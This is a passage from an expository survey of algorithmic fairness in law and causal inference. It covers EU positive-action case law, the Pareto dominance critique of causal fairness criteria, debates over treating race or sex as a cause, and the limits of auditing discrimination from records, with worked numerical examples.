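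Lenders have less freedom. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. A lender therefore cannot replace a woman's income with the income she would have had as a man. Age is a partial exception, because a statistically sound scoring system may use age if it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. Lenders can still drop an input, but it is less clear whether training a model counts as an aspect of a credit transaction.

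### Positive action in the EU

EU law permits positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected attribute. It generally does not require them. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, review the limits that the Court of Justice has set, mostly in cases about jobs for women:

| Case | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Equally qualified women automatically had priority where women were under-represented | Unlawful |
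| *Marschall* (1997) | Equally qualified women had priority unless reasons specific to a male candidate tipped the balance | Lawful |
| *Badeck* (2000) | A minimum share of women, based on their share of graduates, with an individual assessment of every candidate | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | A university could appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man | Unlawful |

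Adding 4 points to the score of every member of group 1 would probably be unlawful because the preference is automatic, as in *Kalanke*, and lets applicants overtake others with better original scores, as in *Abrahamsson*.

Weerts and colleagues describe a correction that might be lawful. The employer treats applicants as equally qualified if their scores fall within a small range, such as 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and prefers applicants from the under-represented group within that range. Someone must then consider each candidate's circumstances and be able to overturn the preference. National law must also permit the measure, and the degree of under-representation must justify it.

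With a range of 4 points, this method would initially rank any two applicants from different groups in the same order as adding 4 points to group 1's scores. The employer's case therefore depends on the individual review and on showing that a 4-point difference is weak evidence of who is better qualified.

*Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) infers from *Badeck* and *Marschall* that corrections before or during training are easier to justify than re-ranking candidates afterwards. Because nobody could review every re-ranking in a large dataset, it also suggests allowing corrections at any stage if there is meaningful human scrutiny. That would relax *Marschall*, where the saving clause protected individual candidates. Weerts and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the stage matters so much. If one group has a larger share of qualified applicants, any method that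 forces equal selection rates must favour some people over others with similar prospects. Doing this during training produces what they call a hidden quota.

EU law can also restrict corrections that take a benefit away. *Cresco Investigation* (2019) concerned an Austrian law that gave members of certain churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. Weerts and colleagues explain that the Court of Justice required employers to extend the benefit to other workers instead of withdrawing it. A correction that takes 2 points from group 0 might face a similar objection, although an employer with a fixed number of jobs cannot offer a job to everyone.

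Some group-aware corrections are not positive action. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment, and that Breeze was obliged to act. Weerts and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biased training data. If recruiters underrated women, a correction that makes the ratings more accurate prevents discrimination and gives women no advantage.

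The developer needs evidence of how large the bias is. If women's ratings are 3 points too low and the model adds 5, the extra 2 points are a preference. Choosing a better measure of performance avoids this problem. It is also safer in the United States, because section 703(l) has no exception for adjustments that make scores more accurate.

### The Pareto dominance theorem

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that satisfying a causal criterion can harm the people it is meant to protect. They examine five criteria, using college admissions as their example. Two are counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness, which limit the effect of race on decisions. The other three concern what would happen to applicants after each possible decision:

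- Counterfactual predictive parity: among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in each racial group.
- Counterfactual equalized odds: the college admits the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- Conditional principal fairness: the college admits the same share of each group among applicants with similar characteristics and the same prospects of graduating, both if admitted and if rejected.

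A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another available policy that every decision-maker prefers. In the admissions example, all the decision-makers want more graduates, and they differ only in how much they value diversity, which none of them opposes. By the theorem, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness (including counterfactual fairness) is strongly dominated. Exceptions exist, but a distribution drawn at random has zero probability of being one. The result does not always hold for counterfactual predictive parity, but it does in common cases such as the admissions example.

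Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants. Race affected educational opportunities, which affected academic preparation and test scores, and the college saw only race and test scores. For every criterion, another policy would have produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group than the policy that met the criterion. To satisfy counterfactual fairness, or path-specific fairness for the path through opportunities and test scores, the college had to admit everyone with the same probability.

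Counterfactual fairness leads to this lottery because it requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance over all the test scores that applicant might have had in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, the average can equal that maximum only if every value in it does. If any score was possible, everyone in the other group must have the same maximum chance, and repeating the argument from that group gives everyone in the first group the same chance too. Adding age, which race does not affect, would not help much, because the college could then select by age but still not by test score.

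The lottery result has exceptions. If a change of race would shift every applicant's score by the same amount, as in Chiappa and Gillam's linear model, the college can use cut-offs that differ by that amount. Criteria that apply to averages, such as Nabi and Shpitser's, do not require a lottery, although the resulting policies are usually still dominated. A ban on the direct path alone does not require one either, because the test score stays the same when race changes along that path. The result therefore does not show that a ban on direct discrimination would make admissions random.

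The theorem also compares each policy with every feasible alternative, lawful or not. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that in their setting every undominated policy uses a cut-off for each group, and these cut-offs generally differ. Section 703(l) forbids different cut-offs on employment tests, *Students for Fair Admissions* rules out most uses of race in admissions, and EU law allows only flexible preferences between similarly qualified candidates. A dominated policy may therefore be the best lawful one. The assumed preferences also exclude those of anyone who objects to judging two people with the same score differently because of race.

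Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the causal constraints and choose the policy with the best expected outcomes, counting diversity as one of them. This would often mean returning to separate cut-offs. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts the theorem and proposes a measure of fairness that many undominated policies can satisfy. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) makes the separate criticism that causal criteria can favour intuitively unfair policies even when the protected attribute has no causal effect on the decision.

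### True differences between groups

Legislators sometimes deliberately accept a loss of accuracy. Sargeant and Magnusson argue in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2025) that the law allows decisions to reflect some true differences between groups but not others. For example, UK financial firms may use age to price risk, but insurers generally may not charge men and women different premiums, even if their average risks differ. UK law has no general defence of justification for direct discrimination, so an accurate prediction does not excuse it.

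Sargeant and Magnusson therefore separate true differences between groups from a model's errors. Suppose that 10 per cent of one group and 14 per cent of another would default on a loan, but a model predicts 11 and 19 per cent. It overestimates the risk by 1 point for the first group and by 5 for the second. Their proposed standard, conditional estimation parity, requires the average error to be the same for both groups among people with the same legitimate characteristics. The lender is responsible for the 4-point difference in error, but whether it may act on the true 4-point difference in risk is a legal question.

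This is a useful way to think about a correction, but it is hard to test because nobody observes the true probabilities. A rule that relies on a true difference between groups can also require justification, as when a minimum height excludes most women.

Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal drew these distinctions in a case about credit scoring. A bank had refused a man credit for online purchases using a score based on sex, first language, age and place of residence. The bank awarded points according to how common bad credit records were in each group, and did not ask about his income. He would have received the credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine. It accepted that age might be relevant for young people with little credit history, but held that the bank could not use sex, whatever the statistics showed.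 It said the bank should have assessed his own income, debts, assets and employment.

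## Whether race or sex can be treated as a cause

The Finnish tribunal found that the man whom the bank refused would have received the credit if he had been a woman. There, this meant that the bank's formula gave women more points. It could also mean that, as a woman, he would have had a different career, income and credit history, which nobody can determine from the formula. Causal fairness criteria often rely on claims of this second kind. Critics object that nobody can change a person's race or sex, so its effect is undefined. They separately object that race and sex partly consist of the social facts that a causal graph shows as mediators, so "the same person, but white" is not a coherent comparison.

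### The manipulability objection

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin summed up the first objection to treating race or sex as a cause in the slogan "no causation without manipulation". In their framework, a cause is a treatment, such as a drug, that an experimenter could at least in principle give to a person or withhold. Nobody can change an applicant's race before a job interview.

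Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that timing makes the problem worse. Schooling, speech and work history develop after birth, so they may be effects of race. Holding them constant removes part of the effect of race, while letting them vary produces a different person. She compares this to asking how many people would have used the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017. Many earlier events would also have had to be different, so nobody can change the inauguration alone.

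The economist James Heckman replied that an effect can be well defined even if nobody can measure it. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, repeat an analogy with smoking. Researchers are not allowed to make people smoke, but they can estimate the effects of smoking by comparing similar smokers and non-smokers. The analogy to race or sex is imperfect because a smoker can quit.

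In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed treating the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause instead. A recruiter can receive either of two versions of an application that suggest different races, and everything that happened to the applicant beforehand counts as background. The recruiter is then responsible only for their own response to race, not for earlier discrimination at school. This is close to how disparate treatment law assigns responsibility.

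Under this approach, an analyst should not control for anything that the perception of race may have influenced. In *United States v. Johnson* (2015), the federal government accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of discriminating against Latino drivers, and its expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms. The judge found the analysis inadequate, partly because it did not control for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards deputies. But deputies observe that behaviour after seeing the driver, and the driver's perceived ethnicity may affect what they record. Controlling for the recorded behaviour could therefore hide discrimination.

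Some decisions have no clear moment when the decision-maker first perceives race. Police commanders already know which neighbourhoods are mostly Black when they decide where to send officers, so an analyst cannot separate what they knew before perceiving race from what they knew after.

### The constitution objection

Kohler-Hausmann considers the practical difficulty of changing someone's race a side issue. Her own argument runs as follows:

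1. To isolate the effect of race, an analyst compares two people who are identical except for race.
2. This requires race to be separable from everything the analyst holds constant, such as schooling, address and work history.
3. According to social constructivism, which most scholars of race accept, racial categories are not biological. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and unequal access to jobs created them, and social practices still give skin colour and names their meaning.
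4. On this view, schooling and address are not merely effects of race. They help to constitute it, so an analyst who holds them constant has not compared two people who differ only in race.
5. The analyst has changed only a sign of race, such as a name. If race were nothing more than its signs, disliking Black people would be like disliking people with freckles, and the law would have no special reason to forbid it.
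6. An effect of the sign therefore cannot identify discrimination by itself. That also requires an account of what the category is and a moral view of how its members should be treated.

Kohler-Hausmann's title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper. She agrees that the shopkeeper would have charged Murphy without the make-up, and that this is discrimination. But she thinks people recognise it as discrimination because of what they know about race in America, not because the outcome changed with the make-up.

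She takes the same view of experiments with matched job applications. In the best-known experiment, white-sounding names received 50 per cent more calls from employers than Black-sounding names. She accepts such results as evidence because most people believe equally qualified applicants deserve the same treatment. In *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019), the philosopher Lily Hu adds that researchers compare Greg with Jamal, rather than Katie with Claire, because only the first pair of names reflects a history of racial inequality.

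Employers may interpret the same qualification or behavior differently depending on an applicant's race or sex. If a man and a woman with the same résumé both wear a skirt to an interview, employers will see the man's choice as unusual. Whether rejecting him is sex discrimination depends partly on what employers are allowed to expect men to wear. Similarly, a recruiter may assume that a Black applicant's high-school diploma comes from a worse school than a white applicant's.

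Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument for legal purposes. A legislature can choose, for historical reasons, which attributes to protect and still set a simple test for whether an employer has relied on them. Title VII lists race but not freckles, so a court does not have to explain in every case why one is protected and the other is not.

Step 4 is harder to answer because, if schooling and address are part of race, the line between a direct and an indirect effect depends on how the analyst defines race. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that causation alone cannot separate disparate treatment from disparate impact. She questions whether a state programme that excluded any child who had ever worn pink could be neutral between the sexes. EU law partly accommodates this point, because courts can treat a criterion inextricably linked to a protected attribute as if it were that attribute.

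### Choosing a counterpart

Path-specific methods might seem to meet Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because they let a person's record change along with their race. Hu argues in Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) that they leave the analyst with no way to decide how much it should change. Her example is Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at Pomona High School, which is predominantly Black. He has at least three possible white counterparts:

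| Counterpart's school | Grade average | Basis for the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Pomona | 3.7 | None |
| Pomona | 3.9 | Average racial gap at the school |
| Diamond Ranch, a mostly white school nearby | 3.82 | Average racial gap nationwide |

Suppose an employer rejects Jamal because it requires an average of 3.85. With the school's gap, his counterpart has a 3.9 and would have passed, so the rejection looks unfair. With the national gap, it does not, because his counterpart would also have been rejected. A statistician might prefer the school's gap because it concerns students more like Jamal, but if he had been white, he might have attended Diamond Ranch instead. Better data would make each estimate more precise but would not show which one to use.

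Hu also considers the method circular. If its results match people's views about fairness, the causal analysis has added little, and if they do not, people will change their minds about which paths are unfair. This criticism is too sweeping, because people who agree that a path is unfair may still not know how much of a gap it accounts for. In the hiring example, the path through career gaps accounts for 3 points and the path through the skills test accounts for 6, which nobody could have learned from moral reasoning alone.

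She would begin instead with the outcomes a just procedure should produce. A US employer that followed this advice too closely could face the same problem as the city in *Ricci*, which discarded test results because of the successful candidates' race.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, trace the difficulty of choosing a counterpart back to the philosophy of counterfactuals. On David Lewis's influential account, a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. Judging similarity is difficult even when race is not involved. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, yet a world in which the button failed would be much more similar to the actual one than a world after a nuclear war.

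Lewis's guidance on judging similarity between possible worlds, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, does not help with social categories. Kasirzadeh and Smart imagine that a university rejects a Latina applicant called Nora. To decide whether it would have admitted her if she had not been Latina, someone has to choose which facts about her stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that developers explain in advance what they take race to be, whom they consulted, how they judge similarity and what they lose by reducing race to a variable.

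They also suggest that counterfactual fairness may be compatible only with a biological view of race. Part of their case rests on the mistaken claim that the criterion keeps everything else about the person the same. Kusner and colleagues' procedure also changes whatever the protected attribute influences. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) make this reply in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, but it does not answer step 4 of Kohler-Hausmann's argument, because an arrow from race to income still treats the two as separate things.

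### What a decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin's solution assumes that a decision-maker can perceive race separately from the rest of an application. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question this assumption using the example of an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who is talking to herself and waving a stick. In one version, she also has warts and a pointed hat. Viewers of that version see a witch casting a spell, rather than the same behaviour by a different kind of person.

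Race can also change how people interpret behaviour. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. In another study, people were more likely to classify someone in high-status clothing as white. Other studies found that Black-sounding names led people to make assumptions about class and criminal records.

This creates a problem for researchers who study, for example, whether prosecutors charge Black defendants more often. They usually control for criminal record and social class and call the remaining difference the effect of race. But if perceiving a defendant as Black includes assumptions about class, controlling for class removes part of that effect. A researcher may have a good reason to do so, such as believing that prosecutors should treat defendants with the same record alike. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann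 object that this is a moral judgement about who is similarly situated, which researchers present as a technical choice.

The same issue arises in a flip test. Suppose a hiring model scores an application 4 points lower when the name changes from Greg to Jamal, but only 1 point lower if both versions state that the applicant has no criminal record. An auditor cannot tell from statistics which figure is the effect of race. The law is clearer, since an employer that assumes a Black applicant has a criminal record is treating him worse because of race. The auditor should therefore report the 4 points if real applications do not mention criminal records. The 1-point result helps explain where the difference comes from.

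### Signals and bundles

Defenders of causal models have several replies to the constitution objection. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger proposes that experiments that vary applicants' names change a signal of race, not race itself. Such an experiment shows how an employer responds to that signal, which is one way race affects hiring. It does not require anyone to imagine the applicant living a different life. This approach fits disparate treatment law, which concerns what the employer did with the information it had.

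Mossé and colleagues object that the original problem returns. If a person's university or neighbourhood is part of their race, changing only the name still separates things that belong together. Weinberger can avoid this by calling the university and neighbourhood signals too, but then race consists of little except appearance and ancestry. Some philosophers accept this narrower view. They agree that society gives race its importance but deny that a person's school or income is part of it, so they can reject step 4.

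The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow instead describe race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. A researcher can change some of these without changing the rest, and then report the effect of the element that changed. Kohler-Hausmann replies that the elements get their meaning from how they fit together, so changing one may alter the others.

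Mossé and colleagues explain that if researchers flooded a city with applications from people called Jamal, employers might start to see the name differently. That is a good reason not to use a small experiment to predict the effects of a major social change. It matters much less to an auditor who runs a few thousand test applications through a company's software, because those applications will not change what a name means.

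### Causal abstraction

Mossé and colleagues defend the idea that race itself can be a cause. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, "because it was crimson" and "because it was red" are both correct explanations, although nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade.

"Red" and "crimson" cannot go in one causal graph, because an analyst has to be able to change each variable independently and anything crimson is also red. Mossé and colleagues therefore use two graphs, one for broad colours and one for exact shades, and a rule that matches each shade to a colour. In this approach, which they call causal abstraction, the match is consistent if changing the shade has the same effect on the bird in their example as the corresponding change of colour.

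Race is the broad category in their account, and the detailed graph contains the facts that constitute it, such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling. Changing race then means changing some of these facts, so step 4 no longer prevents race from being a cause. An experiment with two résumés measures the effect of race if

P(interview | race 1) − P(interview | race 2) = P(interview | résumé 1) − P(interview | résumé 2)

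where each race or résumé is set by intervention. This holds only if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect. Suppose that changing an applicant's name, neighbourhood or membership of a Black student society each lowers a score by about 3 points. An auditor could reasonably call this a 3-point effect of race. If the changes lower the score by 1, 8 and 0 points, a single figure would be misleading, and the auditor should report each result separately.

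The résumés must also represent people whom it is fair to compare. Few real people may have the record given to Jamal in the experiment, but the comparison is still useful to someone who believes those few deserve the same treatment as white applicants with that record. Mossé and colleagues do not claim that existing experiments meet either condition. They answer the claim that race cannot in principle be a cause, but their account supports Kohler-Hausmann's view that finding discrimination requires moral judgement.

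They also distinguish two questions that critics tend to combine. In their example, a child called Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. One can ask whether she would be allowed to if she were an adult, or if society had different expectations of children. Similarly, one can ask whether the employer would have hired the man in a skirt if he were a woman, or if skirts were normal for men. Discrimination law normally uses a comparator to answer the question about changing the person, while a campaign to change dress codes is concerned with the norm.

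### Counterfactual situation testing

Alvarez and Ruggieri respond to the constitution objection by changing the comparison. In ordinary situation testing, an analyst compares the decisions on people who resemble the complainant in two groups, such as women and men with similar salaries. Alvarez and Ruggieri consider this unfair if being a woman has lowered the complainant's salary. In their method, counterfactual situation testing, the analyst takes the following steps:

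1. Use a structural causal model to estimate what the complainant's record would have been if she were a man.
2. Find a chosen number of women whose records are closest to her actual record.
3. Find the same number of men whose records are closest to her counterfactual record.
4. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's.

In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. The model estimates that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The analyst therefore compares women who earn about 35,000 with men who earn about 51,000.

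The method includes a margin of error. With k people in each group, and refusal rates of p for the women and q for the men, the lower limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is

(p − q) − 1.645 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / k]

Suppose that the bank refused 12 of the 15 women and 6 of the 15 men. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of about 13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri found more potential cases of discrimination with their method than with ordinary situation testing, including some in models that satisfied counterfactual fairness. Separate tests for sex and race also missed discrimination against people because of their combination of sex and race.

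A large difference in refusal rates does not show that the bank treated men and women differently. If it refuses everyone who earns less than 40,000, it will refuse all the women in the comparison and none of the men, a difference of 100 percentage points. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore designed the method for indirect discrimination and describe its results as prima facie evidence. The bank could still try to justify its use of salary.

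The method also requires more than the law does. The estimate of 50,796 depends on how much of the pay gap the model attributes to sex, which raises the same problem as Jamal's grades. After *Essop*, a UK claimant need only show that the salary requirement excludes more women than men.

### Comparators in court

Courts continue to use hypothetical comparators despite these objections. The EU directives refer to how an employer would treat another person, and under *Bostock* a court changes one fact at a time. Judges can do this without a complete theory of race, but they have to choose which facts stay the same, and that choice can determine the outcome of the case.

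Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of *United States v. Lamar* (2015), in which a federal court in New York considered undercover operations where agents recruited people to rob drug dealers. None of the 95 defendants in 18 such cases was white. The judge still refused to order the government to disclose how it had chosen its targets, partly because the defendants had no evidence that agents had left alone a white person who had told an informant about robbing drug dealers. Kohler-Hausmann, who submitted an expert report in the case, argues that the authorities can always find some further difference between groups unless a court first decides which differences are fair grounds for a decision.

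A flip test on software avoids much of this difficulty. Its result is well defined whatever race or sex is, because the test measures only how the program's output changes when an input changes. If that input is a name, the auditor must show that the name signals race before calling the result an effect of race. Courts can disagree about such links, as the Danish dispute over "non-Western" origin shows. A result of zero is weaker evidence than a nonzero result, because the program might respond to a different signal of race.

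A flip test cannot establish how race or sex has shaped someone's life. In the hiring example, changing the entry for group membership reveals the 5-point deduction but not whether belonging to group 1 caused anyone's career gap. A claimant can challenge the career-gap penalty as disparate impact without knowing what caused the gaps. But a developer who replaces a woman's career history with the one she would have had as a man needs to know how her sex affected her career, and has to defend a particular account of how her life would have gone.

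## What audit data can and cannot show

To estimate how sex affected a woman's career, or whether recruiters held it against her, an auditor usually has only records of past applicants. The same records can fit several explanations. Suppose a bank records each applicant's sex, income and result. Men and women have the same incomes, and the bank approves 68 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women. Either of these policies would produce those records:

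- The bank ignores sex but checks for other debts. It approves 80 per cent of applicants without other debts and 40 per cent of applicants with them. Half of the women have other debts, compared with 30 per cent of the men.
- The bank ignores other debts and approves women less often than men.

An auditor who compares men and women with the same income will find a direct effect of 8 points in both cases. Under the policy of checking debts, this finding is wrong because the whole gap passes through debts, a mediator missing from the records. To correct the error, the auditor needs data on debts, not just more records of the same kind.

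Statisticians call an effect identified if every causal model that agrees with the assumed graph and the data gives it the same value. If the auditor's graph rules out hidden mediators, the direct effect is identified and equals 8 points. If the graph allows a hidden mediator, the direct effect could be 8 points, zero or another value.

### Questions about the model and questions about society

If software made the decisions and the auditor can run it, experiments such as a flip test avoid some of these difficulties.

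| Question | Method | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the score change when the recorded sex changes? | Flip test | Whether the changed field or signal represents sex |
| How much does the career-gap penalty add to the gap? | Rerun the software without the penalty | Applicants' groups and the chosen baseline |
| Did human recruiters treat women worse in the past? | Estimate from records | A correct graph and data on what the recruiters knew |
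| Does being a woman cause career gaps? | Estimate from records | A contested graph of society |

An auditor who relies on a causal graph when an experiment would suffice can miss obvious discrimination. In *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026) simulated 10,000 credit applicants and directly lowered women's chances of approval. Using the correct graph, they estimated that 43 per cent of applicants would get a different result if their sex changed along the forbidden paths. The estimate fell to 1.2 per cent when they left out the arrow from sex to the decision, but barely changed when they added a false arrow.

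Under the proposal, the bank publishes the graph the auditor will use, and a result below 5 per cent counts as compliant. A bank that left out the arrow that would reveal discrimination would therefore pass. If sex was an input to the model, a flip test would have revealed the problem regardless of the graph.

### Four assumptions

Auditors have to answer questions about past human decisions, or about society, from records. The usual estimates of direct and indirect effects then depend on four assumptions.

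**No hidden common causes.** Binkyte and colleagues consider hidden causes of race or sex unlikely, but a hidden cause of both a mediator and the decision can also distort the result. Suppose a recommendation from a current employee helps applicants pass the skills test and also impresses the recruiter. If members of group 1 find the test harder, those who pass are more likely to have had a recommendation than other applicants who pass. Comparing only people who passed will then make the recruiter's treatment of group 1 look more favorable than it is.

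The auditor needs people from both groups with comparable records, a condition called overlap. If everyone who attended a women's college is a woman, the records cannot show how recruiters would have treated a man with the same education. Small groups also make it hard to draw conclusions. In a group of 20 applicants with a selection rate of 40 per cent, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends statistical tests that adapt to a group's size and report when it is too small for a conclusion.

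The auditor needs a correct causal graph, which means knowing which variables are mediators, which are confounders, and which way the arrows between them run. Reclassifying a mediator as a confounder moves its share of the gap from the indirect effect to the spurious effect.

Audit data can mislead when a past decision affected who appears in it. Binkyte and colleagues give the example of an auditor who uses trade-union records to investigate bias against liberal job applicants. Liberals join unions more often, and so do people who get the job. Rejected conservatives are therefore unlikely to appear in the records, so the conservatives who do appear will seem unusually successful.

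An employer's staff records can mislead in the same way. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company, and half of each group are strong candidates. The company hires all the strong candidates and half of the weaker men, but none of the weaker women. It later promotes 60 per cent of its strong employees and 30 per cent of the weaker ones, regardless of sex. It therefore promotes 50 per cent of the men it hired and 60 per cent of the women. If the records contain no measure of ability, promotions will appear to favour women by 10 percentage points, although the gap exists only because the company discriminated against women when hiring.

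### A variable on both an allowed and a forbidden path

Some path-specific effects cannot be computed even when all four assumptions hold. Suppose an employer interviews applicants who pass a skills test and have no career gap. In group 0, 20 per cent of people have a gap, compared with 50 per cent in group 1. Skills fade during a gap, so 40 per cent of people with a gap pass the test, compared with 80 per cent of people without one. The groups do not otherwise differ. The employer therefore interviews 64 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1.

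A court might accept the effect of lost skills but not the rule against career gaps. Career gaps lie on both paths:

group → career gap → skills test → interview (allowed)

group → career gap → interview (forbidden)

To isolate the forbidden path, the auditor has to leave each group 1 applicant's test result unchanged but replace their career history with the one they would have had in group 0. The result depends on which applicants would have avoided a gap, and nobody can observe the same person in both groups. Each of these assumptions fits the data perfectly:

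| Assumption | Interview rate for group 1 after the change | Effect of the forbidden path |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would have a gap in group 0 would also have one in group 1 | 52% | 12 points |
| Having a gap in one group is unrelated to having one in the other | 48% | 8 points |
| Nobody would have a gap in both groups | 44% | 4 points |

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when this problem arises. Researchers use the term "recanting witness" for a variable like career gaps, which has to behave as if the person belonged to one group along one path and a different group along the other. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), in a graph without hidden variables a path-specific effect is identified if and only if there is no recanting witness. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis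 with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) explains that experiments would not help either, because two models with the same graph can match on all the data and the results of every possible experiment but give different path-specific effects.

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers two mediators, one of which influences the other. Under standard assumptions, an analyst can still compute the direct effect and the effect that passes through the later mediator alone. The analyst can also compute the combined effect of the two paths that begin with the earlier mediator, but not the separate effect of each. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) adds that the effect through the later mediator can still be computed despite some hidden confounding between the earlier mediator and the outcome.

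The problem does not arise in an additive formula, such as the one in the hiring example, because only the average number of career gaps matters. A claimant can also avoid the problem by challenging the practice. If the employer dropped the rule against career gaps and interviewed everyone who passed the test, it would interview 72 per cent of group 0 and 60 per cent of group 1. The difference in interview rates would fall from 24 percentage points to 12, so the rule adds 12 points.

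### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When data do not identify an effect, an auditor can still report the range of values consistent with them. In the interview example, the forbidden path accounts for between 4 and 12 points of the gap. The auditor can therefore reject a claim that the path has no effect, but cannot say how much of the gap the employer must remove.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a general method for calculating such ranges. An algorithm first finds causal graphs that fit the data, and the analyst discards those that contradict what is known about the subject. The method then draws thousands of models that fit the remaining graphs, each with different hidden variables, and reports the interval that contains 95 per cent of the results. This interval depends partly on how likely the analyst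 considered each model beforehand, so it is not guaranteed to contain the true value.

Rho and colleagues applied the method to high risk scores in the COMPAS data. Some intervals were too wide to be useful. The effect of sex through charges and earlier offences lay between −2 and 17 points, and the spurious effect for age lay between −26 and 32 points. For race, the spurious effect had a much narrower interval, from 23 to 28 points. But their graph contained no causal path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects were zero by assumption, and the spurious effect had to account for the whole observed gap of 25 points. The narrow interval is therefore not evidence that the score was free of direct racial discrimination.

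A sensitivity analysis works in the other direction, by asking how strong a hidden variable would have to be to change the conclusion. For the bank at the start of this section, the calculation is simple:

apparent direct effect = effect of debts on approval × difference in how common debts are

0.08 = 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.30)

If debts lower the approval rate by 40 percentage points, they would have to be 20 points more common among women to explain the whole gap, and 10 points more common to explain half of it. An auditor without data on applicants' debts could compare these figures with a survey of household debt.

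Kareem and Çeliktaş added a hidden common cause to their simulation and gradually strengthened it. At the highest strength they tried, the lower limit for the share of affected applicants was still about 21 per cent, above their 5 per cent threshold. This supports a finding of discrimination only if nobody can identify a plausible hidden cause that is stronger. The exact figures should also be treated with caution. In another version of the simulation, the only added penalty was for applicants over 55. Kareem and Çeliktaş report that 38.6 per cent of results in that version depended on sex through forbidden paths, although sex does not influence age in their equations.

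In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) tested common non-causal measures of group fairness on 14 datasets and found that even minor biases in the data could undermine them. An auditor who uses these simpler measures to avoid causal graphs still has to examine how the records were produced.

### How much results change between graphs

With ten variables, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible causal graphs. Discovery algorithms narrow these down by checking which variables remain related when others are held constant, but they often cannot determine which way an arrow points. For example, *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that several graphs fitted the Adult census data equally well.

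Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, measured how much this matters. They repeatedly resampled a dataset, collected every graph that a discovery algorithm considered plausible, and tested counterfactual fairness under each. In a simulation, they calculated the share of rejected people whom a model would have accepted if their protected attribute had been different:

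| Restriction on the graph | Average share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0–68% |
| The attribute comes before the other variables | 60% | 50–71% |
| The attribute does not influence one particular input | 0.3% | 0–5% |

The final restriction produces a confident finding of fairness only because it assumes that the causal graph lacks one arrow. Anyone who disputes that assumption has no reason to accept the finding.

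The results were more stable on the COMPAS data. Valério and colleagues required race, age and sex to come before criminal record, which left 352 graphs, and trained three models without race as an input. Averaged across the graphs, 27 to 42 per cent of white defendants classed as unlikely to reoffend, depending on the model, would have been classed as likely to reoffend if they had been Black. The figure varied far more between models than between graphs. On the Adult data, a similar ordering led to a confident finding of unfairness towards women, but without it the result was uncertain and leaned towards no discrimination.

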